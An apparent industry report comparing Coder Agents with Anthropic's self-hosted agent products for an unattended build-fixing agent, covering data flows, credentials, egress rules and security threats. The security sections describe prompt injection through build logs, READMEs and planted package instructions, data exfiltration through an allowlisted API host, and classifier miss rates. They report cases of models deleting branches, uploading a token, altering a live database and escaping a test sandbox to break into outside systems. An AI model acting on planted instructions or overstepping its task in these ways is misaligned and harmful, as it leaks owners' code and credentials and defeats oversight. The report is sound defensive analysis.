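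Agent Relay rejects sessions started by a Cursor service account because the requests have no email address. A build server that uses such an account therefore can't send a failed build to a Coder workspace this way. When a session runs, the Cursor program waits an hour by default for another message, and then Agent Relay deletes the workspace. The conversation is kept, but any work the agent hasn't pushed is lost.

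The Claude Code version relies on Anthropic's self-hosted environments, where Anthropic allows scheduled tasks to run. A scheduled task should therefore be able to fix the build inside a Coder workspace, but a team would have to test this first because Coder describes only sessions that a developer starts.

### From beta to general availability

In May, Coder described Coder Agents as "still maturing" and warned that its API might change in ways that broke customers' programs. When Coder announced general availability on September 9, it listed four improvements: better durability, stable APIs for background work, finer access roles and auditing, and refinements based on customers' experience. Most of the details are in the notes for version 2.37, released on September 1.

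Coder doesn't define durability. Its detailed release notes include likely examples, such as retrying after a "service unavailable" error and repairing a chat's link to its workspace after someone rebuilds it. Either fault could end an overnight run. The notes don't show how often these faults occurred during the beta, or how often runs fail now.

During the beta, the API's address contained "experimental", and Coder's *Tasks to Chats API Migration* warned that it could change without notice. With version 2.37, Coder (2026) moved the API to a permanent address and kept the old one working for a month. A team that had written its failed-build script in May had to update the script before the next release. Coder still advises customers to read the release notes before every upgrade, because APIs and behaviour may change between versions.

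Administrators can now choose which users and groups may use a particular MCP server, and they can block agents from individual templates. Coder's audit log records changes to models, MCP servers and system instructions. In the same release, however, Coder gave every ordinary member of an organisation access to Coder Agents by default. Limiting access to some members requires a Premium licence.

The upgrade took some work, because each model and MCP server now belongs to a single organisation. Coder moved existing ones to the default organisation, and a company with several organisations had to set up the others itself. The release notes also advised enterprise customers without a test installation to stay on the latest stable version while Coder refined 2.37. So some of the large customers Coder most wants for this product had reason to wait, even after it announced general availability.

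Coder's main evidence that customers built programs around the agent is that nearly 70% of beta workloads came through the API. But Coder doesn't define a workload or give the number of workloads or customers. One company with a script that opened a chat for every new bug report could account for a large share. Introductory access during the beta also had no usage-based limits, which may have encouraged more automated use than customers will pay for. The figure also doesn't measure how many runs produced a fix that anyone accepted.

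This account of how Coder Agents works rests almost entirely on Coder's own documentation, because there is little outside evidence. InfoQ's *Coder Agents Enable Running AI Coding Workflows on Self-Hosted Infrastructure* summarises the beta, quotes Coder's chief executive and mentions some competitors, but doesn't report a test. The Next Web's *Coder launches Agent Relay with SpaceXAI* notes that the announcement named no customer. A team can check much of the documentation for itself, because Coder includes the agent in its open-source Community edition. Coder suggests a pilot with three to five developers and low-risk tasks, such as writing unit tests.

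## How much of Anthropic's system can a customer now run itself?

A customer can now run everything in Claude Managed Agents except the model, but only in the private beta. The two earlier releases, self-hosted sandboxes and Claude Code's self-hosted environments, are open to far more customers but leave the transcript with Anthropic.

### Self-hosted sandboxes for Managed Agents

Anthropic's agent loop and the customer's sandbox communicate through a queue. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the customer runs a worker, a program that regularly checks the queue for new sessions.

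For the failed build, the developer's program starts a session and Anthropic queues it. The worker claims the session and downloads the agent's skills and its memory stores, which hold notes the agent can reuse in later sessions. Claude, running on Anthropic's side, requests a run of the failing test. The worker runs it locally and sends back the output, and Claude chooses the next step. The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its firewall to Anthropic.

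When it announced the feature, Anthropic promised that "files and repositories don't leave" the customer's perimeter. The repository as a whole does stay there, but Anthropic still receives the text of every file Claude reads.

Anthropic also keeps the skills and the memory stores. According to its *Security model*, Anthropic stores earlier versions of each memory store as well. The worker makes a temporary copy in the sandbox, sends any changes back, and deletes the copy when the session ends. If the worker crashes first, the copy stays on the customer's machine until someone removes it.

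The customer has to take over some jobs that Anthropic does in the hosted version. A hosted session can name a GitHub repository, but if a session with a self-hosted sandbox names one, the API rejects the request with an error message that doesn't identify the repository as the cause. A developer who moves the nightly job to a self-hosted sandbox therefore has to remove the repository from the request and get the code into the sandbox another way. The same restriction applies to uploaded files, and to scheduled deployments that use a self-hosted sandbox.

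A crashed worker can also go unnoticed, because a session waits instead of failing when no worker is connected. If the worker crashes on Friday evening and the build breaks on Saturday, the team will find neither a fix nor an error on Monday. The API reports how many workers are polling the queue, so a team could set a monitoring alarm for when that number falls to zero.

In return, the customer chooses the machine's size and software, which helps with builds that need a lot of memory or many processors. A customer that doesn't want to run machines can use a sandbox provider, which holds the code on its own servers under the customer's settings. The choices at launch included Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel, and several others have since published guides, including one for Amazon's Lambda service.

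Anthropic gives the worker its own key, which works for one environment's queue. It advises developers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's commands could read it. Most customers can use a ready-made worker, but those who get Managed Agents through Google's cloud have to write their own.

### MCP tunnels

Moving the sandbox doesn't move the agent's MCP connections, because Anthropic makes those from its own infrastructure. Suppose a company keeps its history of test failures in an internal database behind an MCP server. Even if the sandbox is in the same network as that server, Anthropic's call still comes from outside, and the company's firewall blocks it.

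An MCP tunnel solves this. The customer installs a small gateway inside its network, and the gateway opens a single outbound connection to Anthropic. Anthropic sends its MCP requests back through that connection, so the customer doesn't have to add an inbound firewall rule or give the database a public address. Anthropic describes the traffic as encrypted end to end, but it can still see the results because its agent loop has to pass them to Claude.

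Tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes work independently of each other. An agent in an Anthropic-hosted sandbox can query a company's internal database through a tunnel, so a company that only needs to give agents access to one private service doesn't have to host the sandbox itself.

A company with a self-hosted sandbox can also do without the tunnel by having the worker offer the MCP server's functions as custom tools, which Claude requests like any other command. This takes some programming but avoids waiting for tunnel access. According to Anthropic's current overview, self-hosted sandboxes are in open beta, while tunnels are still in a research preview that customers have to apply for.

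### Claude Code sessions on the customer's machines

Claude Code's self-hosted environments, released in August, let a customer run the harness as well as the sandbox. Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* calls the customer's program a runner. The program resembles the runners many companies already use for automated builds.

A scheduled task can use such an environment. When the build fails, the build server sends the log to the task's web address at Anthropic, as it would for a hosted task. Anthropic's control plane queues a session, and a runner claims it. The runner clones the repository with credentials the customer has set up and starts Claude Code on the customer's machine. Unlike a hosted task with default settings, the session can download a library from an internal server if the company's network rules allow it.

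Each runner handles sessions for one owner at a time, usually the person whose account started the session. By default, it shuts down once its active sessions finish so that the company's own systems can restart it with an empty disk. This keeps one person's code separate from another's, but the company needs at least as many runners as it has people with active sessions.

Customers can keep a fixed number of runners going or use an orchestrator, a separate program that starts a runner for each waiting session. The orchestrator also improves security. In a fixed fleet, every machine that runs the agent's commands also holds the secret that lets runners join the environment. With an orchestrator, that secret stays on a machine that never runs the agent's commands, and each new runner gets a single-use pass instead.

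If a runner dies, Anthropic notices after about a minute and returns the session to the queue, which can take several more minutes. After a session, the runner deletes the working copy or resets it later, which erases any edits Claude hasn't committed. Customers can add a script that runs just before this and could, for example, save the edits to a rescue branch, but it can't run if the machine loses power.

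The repository, build output, company secrets and any files Claude creates stay on the customer's machines. Prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript so that the user can reopen the session on another device. Self-hosted sandboxes divide the data in much the same way, but here the customer also runs the harness, which gives it more control over the software around the agent.

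A customer can also turn on a git proxy, which routes the runner's exchanges with github.com through Anthropic's servers. A company that self-hosts to keep its code away from Anthropic would want to leave the proxy off.

Anthropic offers these environments only on its Team and Enterprise plans, and excludes organisations that have zero data retention (ZDR), an agreement under which Anthropic doesn't keep prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic announced this exclusion in August, and it still applies. The reason is probably that the transcript is stored, though Anthropic doesn't say so. According to its current documentation, Anthropic also excludes organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data.

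Scheduled tasks need their code on GitHub or its self-hosted version, GitHub Enterprise Server. Only sessions started with a particular terminal command can use another code host. The related products Code Review and Claude Security can't yet run in a self-hosted environment.

Anthropic itself recommends its hosted service for most companies, since a self-hosted environment needs engineers to maintain it.

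### Inference through Amazon or Google

In August, the only destination Anthropic described for the conversation was Anthropic itself. Customers can now configure their runners to call Claude through their own accounts with Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform. This helps organisations whose rules require model requests to go through their own cloud accounts.

Each session still sends Anthropic a stream of events containing the prompts, responses and tool results, so the same text now goes to two places. The zero data retention (ZDR) exclusion also still applies.

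Customers who choose this option lose several features. The policies administrators set on Anthropic's website no longer reach the sessions, so the platform team has to put its rules in the runner's settings file. Claude can't search the web through Bedrock. Files users attach to a session don't arrive, which matters little for a nightly build but could affect other tasks.

The option also exposes a credential to the agent. Claude Code calls the model from inside the session, so the session must be able to read the key or token for the cloud account. Anyone who gets code to run there, including through prompt injection, could use that credential to run the model at the customer's expense. Because customers can't hide the credential from the session, Anthropic tells them to give it permission only to call the model.

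An unattended run can also get stuck on a simple network mistake. If the company's firewall blocks the cloud provider, Claude Code may keep retrying for hours before it shows an error, so a task left overnight might still be trying to make its first model call the next morning.

### The whole service except the model

The November beta also moves the control plane inside the company. In the failed-build case, the developer's program makes the same kind of API call as in the hosted version, but sends it to the company's own server. That server runs the agent loop and records each event in the company's database. A worker runs the tests and edits the files. These steps require a connection to Anthropic only if the company has chosen Anthropic to supply the model.

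According to KIberblick, the server program, cma-server, needs the open-source database PostgreSQL, version 16 or later. Anthropic supplies configurations for Docker Compose, for a single machine, and Kubernetes, for running containers across many. Employees can sign in through the company's identity provider, and the server can fetch credentials from the company's own secrets manager. KIberblick also reports that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

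Only the worker's container or virtual machine isolates the agent's shell, and KIberblick reports that a company needs a separate installation for each client or level of trust. A software firm that runs agents on code from ten clients would need ten installations.

The customer also installs the updates, so it should be able to test a new version of the harness before its nightly job uses it.

The beta uses the same API as the hosted service, so customers who switch to it don't have to rewrite an existing agent, according to Vonk. But they can't transfer saved agents or past sessions, KIberblick reports, and have to create the agents again on the new server. Records of earlier runs stay with Anthropic until the customer deletes them.

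### What the November version still sends out

The model's provider still receives everything the agent reads. Administrators can restrict which hosts an agent may contact, but Vonk points out that this restriction doesn't affect what reaches the model.

The customer does choose that provider. Anthropic lists its own API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry and the customer's own gateway, which forwards model requests. By Vonk's reading of the documentation, the server connects only to destinations the customer configures. A company that uses Bedrock would therefore send nothing from the server to Anthropic's API. This goes further than the Bedrock option in Claude Code, where the event stream still goes to Anthropic.

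The default is Anthropic's own Claude API, which has two behaviours that Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention. Vonk and KIberblick both found them in the documentation.

The server attaches three identifiers to every call it makes to the Claude API, for the session, the agent and the environment. They contain no names or content, but they encode when the server created each one. Anthropic can use them to work out which calls belong to the same session or agent. For a nightly job, it could probably tell how often the job runs and how many model calls each run takes. The customer can't turn the identifiers off, but the server doesn't send them to other providers.

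The other behaviour is that when a safety classifier on one of Anthropic's newer models declines a request, the server by default lets another Claude model answer. Anthropic chooses the substitute, which may be less capable, and the server gives no notice of the switch. A team would find out only by reading the session afterwards, so a weaker model could write part of a fix without the reviewer knowing.

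An administrator can turn this off by setting "inference.model_fallback" to false, but then a refusal may end the job. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, explains that a declined request often comes back as an ordinary response marked as a refusal. A program that checks only for errors could therefore miss it. The institute also notes that this kind of fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, so customers of Bedrock, Google or Microsoft would have to plan for refusals whatever the setting.

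The choice of provider also affects where data is processed. Anthropic's "inference_geo" setting controls this, but KIberblick reports that it works only with the Claude API. A company that uses another cloud and wants its data processed in the European Union has to choose a suitable region in that cloud.

The November version is the only form of Managed Agents that a ZDR agreement can cover, because the session history is in the customer's own database. According to Anthropic's announcement, ZDR applies to the model requests as it does to any other call to Claude. Anthropic's overview is narrower and makes the exception only "under Legacy ZDR", so a company with a ZDR agreement should ask whether its version qualifies. The overview makes no similar exception for HIPAA.

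### Which models it accepts

In principle, a gateway can forward a request to another company's model and translate the format on the way. A short description of the beta can make this sound like a supported option. For example, KIberblick says in its summary that readers can choose the model themselves, and its comparison table allows for a "freely chosen provider".

The more specific evidence suggests that the system works only with Claude models. Anthropic writes that customers choose where "requests to Claude" go. Vonk says the gateway sits in front of one of the four listed services and concludes that the customer still depends on a single vendor for the model. Apart from the gateway, every provider on KIberblick's list is a way to reach Claude.

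Anthropic has not confirmed support for non-Claude models. A company might get one to work, but it couldn't count on Anthropic's help if the model misread a tool's instructions or an update broke the translation. It would be safest to treat the November version as a Claude product until Anthropic confirms otherwise in writing.

### What the November version lacks

The self-hosted server doesn't have every feature of the hosted service. KIberblick compiled the most complete published list of missing features from Anthropic's documentation on November 13, with some help from AI. The product is in private beta, so the list may already be out of date.

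Two of the missing features matter for unattended work:

- **Scheduled deployments.** The server can't start an agent at a set time. The company needs its own scheduler.
- **Webhooks.** These are messages that a service sends to another program when something happens, such as the end of a session. Without them, the company's program has to stay connected to the session's event stream or check its status at intervals.

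Neither gap prevents the failed-build job, because the build server starts the session itself. But the server must detect when the agent has finished before it can test the new branch. A weekly check for outdated libraries would need more work, since no outside event starts it.

Customers also can't use Anthropic's cloud sandboxes, its Files API, or its ready-made skills for Word, PowerPoint, Excel and PDF files. These omissions affect office work more than coding. Support for several agents working together is limited. An administrator has to approve each MCP server, code host and web tool before an agent can use it, so the first test of the failed-build agent may stop because nobody has approved GitHub.

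The customer's database keeps every session until somebody deletes it. Vonk warns that the customer must therefore decide how long to keep sessions, and is at fault if nobody does. Logs and source code from an agent that runs every night will accumulate until the customer sets up a way to remove them.

### The reported eight-hour deadline

On November 13 the technology news site The New Stack reported a condition on self-hosting, which its headline described as "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software". *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) quotes the headline and lists the questions it leaves unanswered.

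The "it" in the headline is most likely Anthropic. The headline doesn't define "safety risk", which could mean a security hole in the server, bad behaviour by an agent, or both. "Act" could mean installing an update or shutting the agents down. The consequences of missing the deadline are also unknown, as is whether the eight hours include nights and weekends.

Vonk and KIberblick both studied the documentation in detail and don't mention a deadline. The report could still be right, because Anthropic could have put the condition in the beta contract. But the headline alone is weak evidence for what a customer would have to do, and a company considering the beta should ask its account team for the exact terms. If the deadline applies to updates, it would limit the customer's freedom to test a new version before installing it and require someone to be available at short notice.

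### What still separates it from Coder Agents

For some companies, the data now follows almost the same path in both products. For example, a bank that has settled on Claude and buys it through Bedrock runs the harness, the sandbox and the control plane with either product, and stores the history in its own database. The text of each file the agent reads goes to Bedrock in both cases. Such a bank would have little reason to choose Coder Agents for privacy alone.

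The choice of models still matters to a bank that wants to use an OpenAI model, wants to run a model on its own hardware, or forbids any outside connection. Of the two products, only Coder Agents is known to meet those needs.

Managed Agents is still a toolkit when self-hosted, so the bank's developers would have to write the program around the agent. This matters less to a company that wants to put an agent inside its own product, since it would have to write such a program anyway. Until Anthropic opens the beta more widely, a company outside it can test only Coder's product.

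## Which design limits the damage an unattended agent can do?

The agent that repairs the nightly build reads text that strangers may have written, runs commands on a machine that holds the company's code, and pushes its changes with nobody watching. Four things could go wrong:

- Prompt injection: text in a log, a README or a web page gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions.
- Theft of credentials: a key or token leaves the sandbox, and somebody else uses it.
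- Overstepping: the agent does harm that nobody asked for, for example by deleting a branch that seemed to be in the way.
- Compromise of the control plane: an intruder breaks into the central service, at Anthropic or at the customer, and reads sessions or starts new ones.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written in May, distinguishes the chance of a failure from the damage it could do, which it calls the blast radius. Better models lower the chance, but the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. A person who approved every step could limit the damage, but Claude Code users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, and an unattended agent has no user to ask. Anthropic's engineers therefore put most of their effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach. The post covers Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and the desktop agent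 Claude Cowork, but not Managed Agents. Most of the mistakes it describes could still happen with any coding agent.

### Why self-hosting doesn't stop prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same conversation. If an outside contributor's test prints a sentence addressed to the agent, that sentence reaches the model with the rest of the build log. This is true on Anthropic's servers, in Coder's control plane and in an air-gapped network with its own model. A firewall doesn't help, because the text arrives inside material the company told the agent to read. An air-gapped network probably takes in less text from strangers, but some can still arrive in the outside libraries its programmers use.

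Vetting the agent's tools doesn't solve the problem either, because a GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still load a README with planted instructions. Planted instructions can also affect later runs if they are in a file that the agent reads each time it starts. Starting each night with an empty sandbox doesn't protect against this. Anthropic's engineers expect more attacks on the material that agents load at startup, such as memory and instruction files.

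The first defence is the model's own resistance to attack. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to the model. The second figure matters more for a job that runs every night, because an attacker who can get text into the log can keep trying.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks that auto mode adds. One scans the results of tool calls before Claude reads them and attaches a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to take control of Claude. The other is the classifier that allows or blocks Claude's actions. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not the files and web pages Claude has read, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly.

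Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, on the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex available in July. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's nearest equivalent to that mode.

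This is a good result for the Claude models, but it is weak evidence about auto mode. With Claude Code's permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about two in 2,160 if all three models faced every attempt. Almost all the resistance came from the models, which a Coder customer can use too. The testers had also tuned their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapts to the current model may do better. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is also statistically compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

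The programmer Simon Willison, who writes often about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals whatever data it can find. Because fetching a helper is an ordinary step in running tests, Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would catch the attack. He would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

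Coder mentions no comparable screening of what the agent reads in its descriptions of its architecture and administrator controls. A customer who connects Claude to Coder Agents gets the model's resistance but not Claude Code's classifier.

Screening can also fail when a user is tricked into giving a harmful instruction, as Anthropic found in an internal exercise in February. A researcher got an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step telling Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no basis for blocking this, because the instruction came from the user. A program that pastes a raw build log into a Managed Agents session as a user message creates the same weakness. Anthropic's engineers concluded that only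 limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

### Which secrets the agent's commands can reach

An agent can't leak a key that its sandbox doesn't contain. Both companies apply this principle, but they protect different keys.

In Managed Agents, a vault keeps keys for outside services such as Sentry out of the sandbox by giving the agent's programs a placeholder. If a program needs the real key, the developer still has to put it in the sandbox.

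Coder keeps model keys out of the workspace so, as it points out, a compromised library or rogue process there has no model key to steal. Self-hosted Claude Code loses this protection when it calls Claude through a customer's Amazon or Google account.

But the git token in the failed-build job is probably more valuable than the model key, because a thief could use it to copy or change the company's code, whereas the model key would let them run up a bill. Coder stores git logins centrally, but it runs commits and pushes in the workspace, so the agent's commands must be able to use the login there. They can also read any database password or registry token that the template puts in the workspace. Coder criticises agents installed inside workspaces because they can reach everything the workspace can reach. Except for the model key, that criticism also applies to Coder's own agent, because its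 commands run in the same place.

With self-hosted Claude Code, the customer decides how to supply git credentials. Anthropic advises against building a long-lived credential into the machine image, because any user's session running on that image could read it. It recommends a script that creates a short-lived token for each session. Alternatively, the customer can use Anthropic's git proxy. The session logs in to Anthropic with a temporary token, and Anthropic contacts GitHub with the token it stores for the person who created the session. The proxy supplies credentials only for the session's repositories and blocks branch deletions and tag pushes. However, it also routes the company's code through Anthropic.

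The machine can also have its own identity. Cloud providers let a virtual machine use a local address to request credentials for other services in the same account. A session that can reach this address could get whatever access the company has given the machine. Anthropic tells customers to block the address inside the container because ordinary network rules don't intercept that traffic.

| Design | Kept away from the agent's commands | May still be within their reach |
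|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted | Keys in vaults | Keys that programs need in their real form; new tokens that a service sends back |
| Claude Code, self-hosted | The GitHub token, if the customer uses Anthropic's git proxy | Git credentials in the image; the machine's cloud identity; an Amazon or Google key for the model |
| Coder Agents | Model keys | The user's git access; any secret the template supplies |

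An agent under an outsider's influence can't steal a token that is hidden from it, but it can still use the token to push code until the session ends. Its access depends on the token's account, so if a build server starts Coder's agent with a senior programmer's token, the agent can change everything that programmer can. A service account with access to only one repository would limit the damage, and this works equally well with Anthropic's products.

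### What can leave through an allowed host

Egress rules, which limit the hosts a sandbox can contact, are the main protection once an agent has gone wrong. The two designs differ in who writes these rules.

A Claude Code scheduled task on Anthropic's servers comes with a default list of allowed hosts, which gives some protection even if the customer does nothing to restrict outgoing traffic. There is no default list on the customer's own machines. Anthropic tells customers to block all outgoing traffic except to the hosts they need, but says the product "can't verify or enforce this". By default, Claude can run shell commands on those machines without asking for approval, so it can try to contact any host the network permits.

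Coder also lets the customer set the rules, in the template. These can be very strict because the workspace doesn't contact the model. If the build needs no outside packages, the workspace only has to connect to the control plane and the company's git server. Coder recommends separate, stricter templates for agents, but by default agents may use every template, including those written for people who need wide network access. An administrator therefore also has to block agents from using the permissive templates.

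Coder intends to enforce allowed hostnames and push targets but doesn't do so yet, so a team has to build those limits itself.

Even a strict list of allowed destinations can let stolen data out. An outsider reported such a case in Claude Cowork, whose list had to include Anthropic's API because the product doesn't work without it. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

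Anthropic's engineers now regard each entry on the allowlist as permission to use every function the host offers, with anyone's account. They had previously thought of the list as a set of safe destinations. They fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

If the failed-build agent uses a self-hosted Claude Code runner, the runner has to reach Anthropic's API, so a company firewall that checks only the hostname could leave a similar path open. A Coder workspace can work without access to that host, but it still needs a git server. If that server is github.com, an attacker with an account there might receive the company's code through the same host that receives the agent's fix. A git server inside the company would remove most of that risk.

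Some traffic bypasses the sandbox's rules. When an administrator enables web search in Coder Agents, the model provider runs the search, so a query could carry company data out even if the workspace has no internet access. Anthropic makes a Managed Agents session's MCP connections itself, so the rules of a customer's sandbox don't cover them either. A team that wants a closed environment has to check the agent's tools as well as the firewall.

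The rules also have to work as intended. The Record reported in July that Claude models in a security test had reached real companies' systems because someone had mistakenly left a network path open. The models took those systems for part of the exercise. In a related case, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. These were tests of hacking ability, and a build agent isn't asked to hack. Still, a company should try to reach a forbidden host from inside the sandbox before relying on the rules.

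### When the agent does more than anyone asked

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its models went too far. In one case, a model deleted branches on a shared git server after misreading an instruction. In another, a model uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a computing cluster, and in a third, a model tried to change the structure of a live database. In each case the model was trying to finish its job, and no attacker was involved. A build agent could do something similar if a test failed because a database rejected the password and the agent looked for a different one.

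Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier mainly for such cases. In March it published these error rates:

| Test set | Number of actions | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% that were harmless |
| Real cases of overstepping | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most relevant one for an unattended agent, but it is based on about nine misses. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A saved prompt for a nightly job should therefore state what the agent may change, because the classifier is more likely to mistake a broad prompt for consent.

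Anthropic presented stronger results in August. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects.

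Auto mode's advantage over human reviewers is a good reason for people who approve commands all day to switch to it. That advantage matters less for the nightly build, where nobody reviews commands and the remaining 11% would go ahead.

In a separate pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

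Auto mode did far worse in an outside test, missing 81% of the risky actions in 128 scenarios about running servers, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The test probably used the March version, since Machine Heart cites the 93% approval rate from that month's post. The scenarios were also deliberately ambiguous, whereas the commands in Anthropic's August study were clearly dangerous. The miss rate appears to depend heavily on how obvious the danger is, so none of these percentages predicts how often a nightly run will go wrong.

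Many of the misses in that test happened because auto mode doesn't send edits inside the project folder to the classifier, on the grounds that a person can review them later. But some files in a repository control how a company deploys its software. A harmful change to one of those can go unnoticed until someone reads the pull request, so a team shouldn't let the agent merge its own fixes.

Coder Agents has no approval step for ordinary tool calls, and Coder doesn't describe a classifier that takes its place. Instead, the agent can use only the tools it has been given and connect only to workspaces that belong to the chat's owner. These fixed limits are more predictable than a classifier, but they don't stop destructive commands that the owner has permission to run. Claude Code therefore has an extra check against overstepping that Coder's agent lacks. Neither company has published a comparison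 of how often the two agents take unwanted actions when they use the same model.

### If someone breaks into the control plane

A customer of Anthropic's hosted services depends on Anthropic's security. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours by using flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report on the incident.

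Cathedral's agents could reach data including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said the researchers hadn't reached users' conversations with Claude, its source code or model weights. The researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

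Cathedral was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays researchers to find flaws. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that also draws on the Post, gives the two companies' conflicting accounts. Cathedral said the findings showed a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences of important technology companies, and that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

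Each company has an interest in its own account. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, security chief of Cognition, which also sells a coding agent, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He judged that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

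The incident is weak evidence that Managed Agents customers' sessions are in danger, since Anthropic says the intruders were in business systems and not in the service that runs agents. But Anthropic's reported list of what stayed safe doesn't include the credentials that customers keep in vaults, and a customer could reasonably ask about those. Self-hosting wouldn't have protected the contact details, because a company that buys the self-hosted version from Anthropic is still in Anthropic's sales records.

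Coder doesn't run any part of the agent service for its customers, so an intruder in Coder's systems would find no customer sessions, although a tampered software update could still reach customers. But each customer has to protect its own control plane and install security fixes.

Researchers found several vulnerabilities in 2026. The advisories often refer to a "workspace agent", meaning the small background program in each workspace, not the AI agent.

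- In May, Coder fixed a flaw in how it verified workspaces on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-46354*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker could obtain a workspace program's access token without logging in. The attacker needed the machine's long random ID, which would usually require some earlier access.
- A second flaw in the same Azure feature let outsiders make Coder's server send web requests for them. CVELogic's *Coder* (2026) rates it as medium and credits two independent discoverers, one of which was Anthropic's security team.
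- In July, the Go vulnerability database's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) listed a flaw that allowed one workspace's program to read and write files in another. CraftedSignal, a site that tracks security advisories, rates it as high and warns that an attacker with an ordinary account might also have run commands there.
- That same month, CraftedSignal's *Coder `coder open app` Session Token Leakage Vulnerability (CVE-2026-55431)* (2026) described how the author of a malicious template could steal a user's login token. The user first had to run a particular command, so a nightly job would be unlikely to trigger it.

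The July file-access flaw is the most serious for unattended agents. Coder keeps each user's workspaces separate, which is supposed to contain an agent that has followed planted instructions. The flaw might have let someone who had gained control of one workspace reach other people's code. Coder fixed it in version 2.34.4 and in three older release lines, before Coder Agents became generally available in version 2.37.

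These flaws were in Coder's general platform, and at least the Azure ones affected releases older than Coder Agents. But the same control plane now also holds the model keys and every agent's conversation, so a break-in there would do a company more damage than before. Coder said in May that the agent had gone through a security review before the beta, but it didn't name the reviewer or give the findings in its announcement.

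The number of advisories doesn't show that Coder is less secure than Anthropic. Coder has to publish its flaws so customers know to update, whereas Anthropic can fix its hosted service without announcing anything. Anthropic's software has had comparable problems. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user agreed to trust the project.

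### Partial self-hosting adds duties without removing the vendor

A company that runs only the sandbox or the Claude Code runner is exposed through both Anthropic's systems and its own network. An intruder who controlled Anthropic's control plane could presumably send commands into the company's network, where the agent may reach more than it could from Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic's runner documentation lists many duties for the customer. Besides following the rules on credentials and egress, the customer should give each session a fresh container and destroy it afterwards. Settings and scripts on the machine must be read-only for the agent, so that one session can't alter the next.

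The customer also has to consider who can start a session. Any member of the company's Anthropic organisation can send work to any of its self-hosted environments. If an administrator has connected the environment to Claude in Slack, by default anyone in the Slack workspace can send it work too, even without a Claude account. Anthropic advises customers to assume that all these people can run code on each machine. A runner with access to the payroll database would therefore be a poor choice for the failed build, even if the build team is careful.

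The runner's scan of each repository also gives limited protection by default. It looks for settings that would give the agent access outside its own folder. When it finds one, it logs a warning and starts the session anyway, unless the customer has chosen the stricter mode. The scan doesn't cover hooks, which are commands a repository can set to run automatically.

The November version of Managed Agents removes Anthropic's control plane from this arrangement, and Coder Agents never used it. The model's provider can still influence the agent, because the harness runs the tool calls that the model returns. An intruder who could alter those calls could choose the agent's next command. Only a company that hosts its own model avoids relying on an outside provider for those calls, and it still needs egress rules in case the model makes a mistake.

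### Which threats depend on where the agent runs

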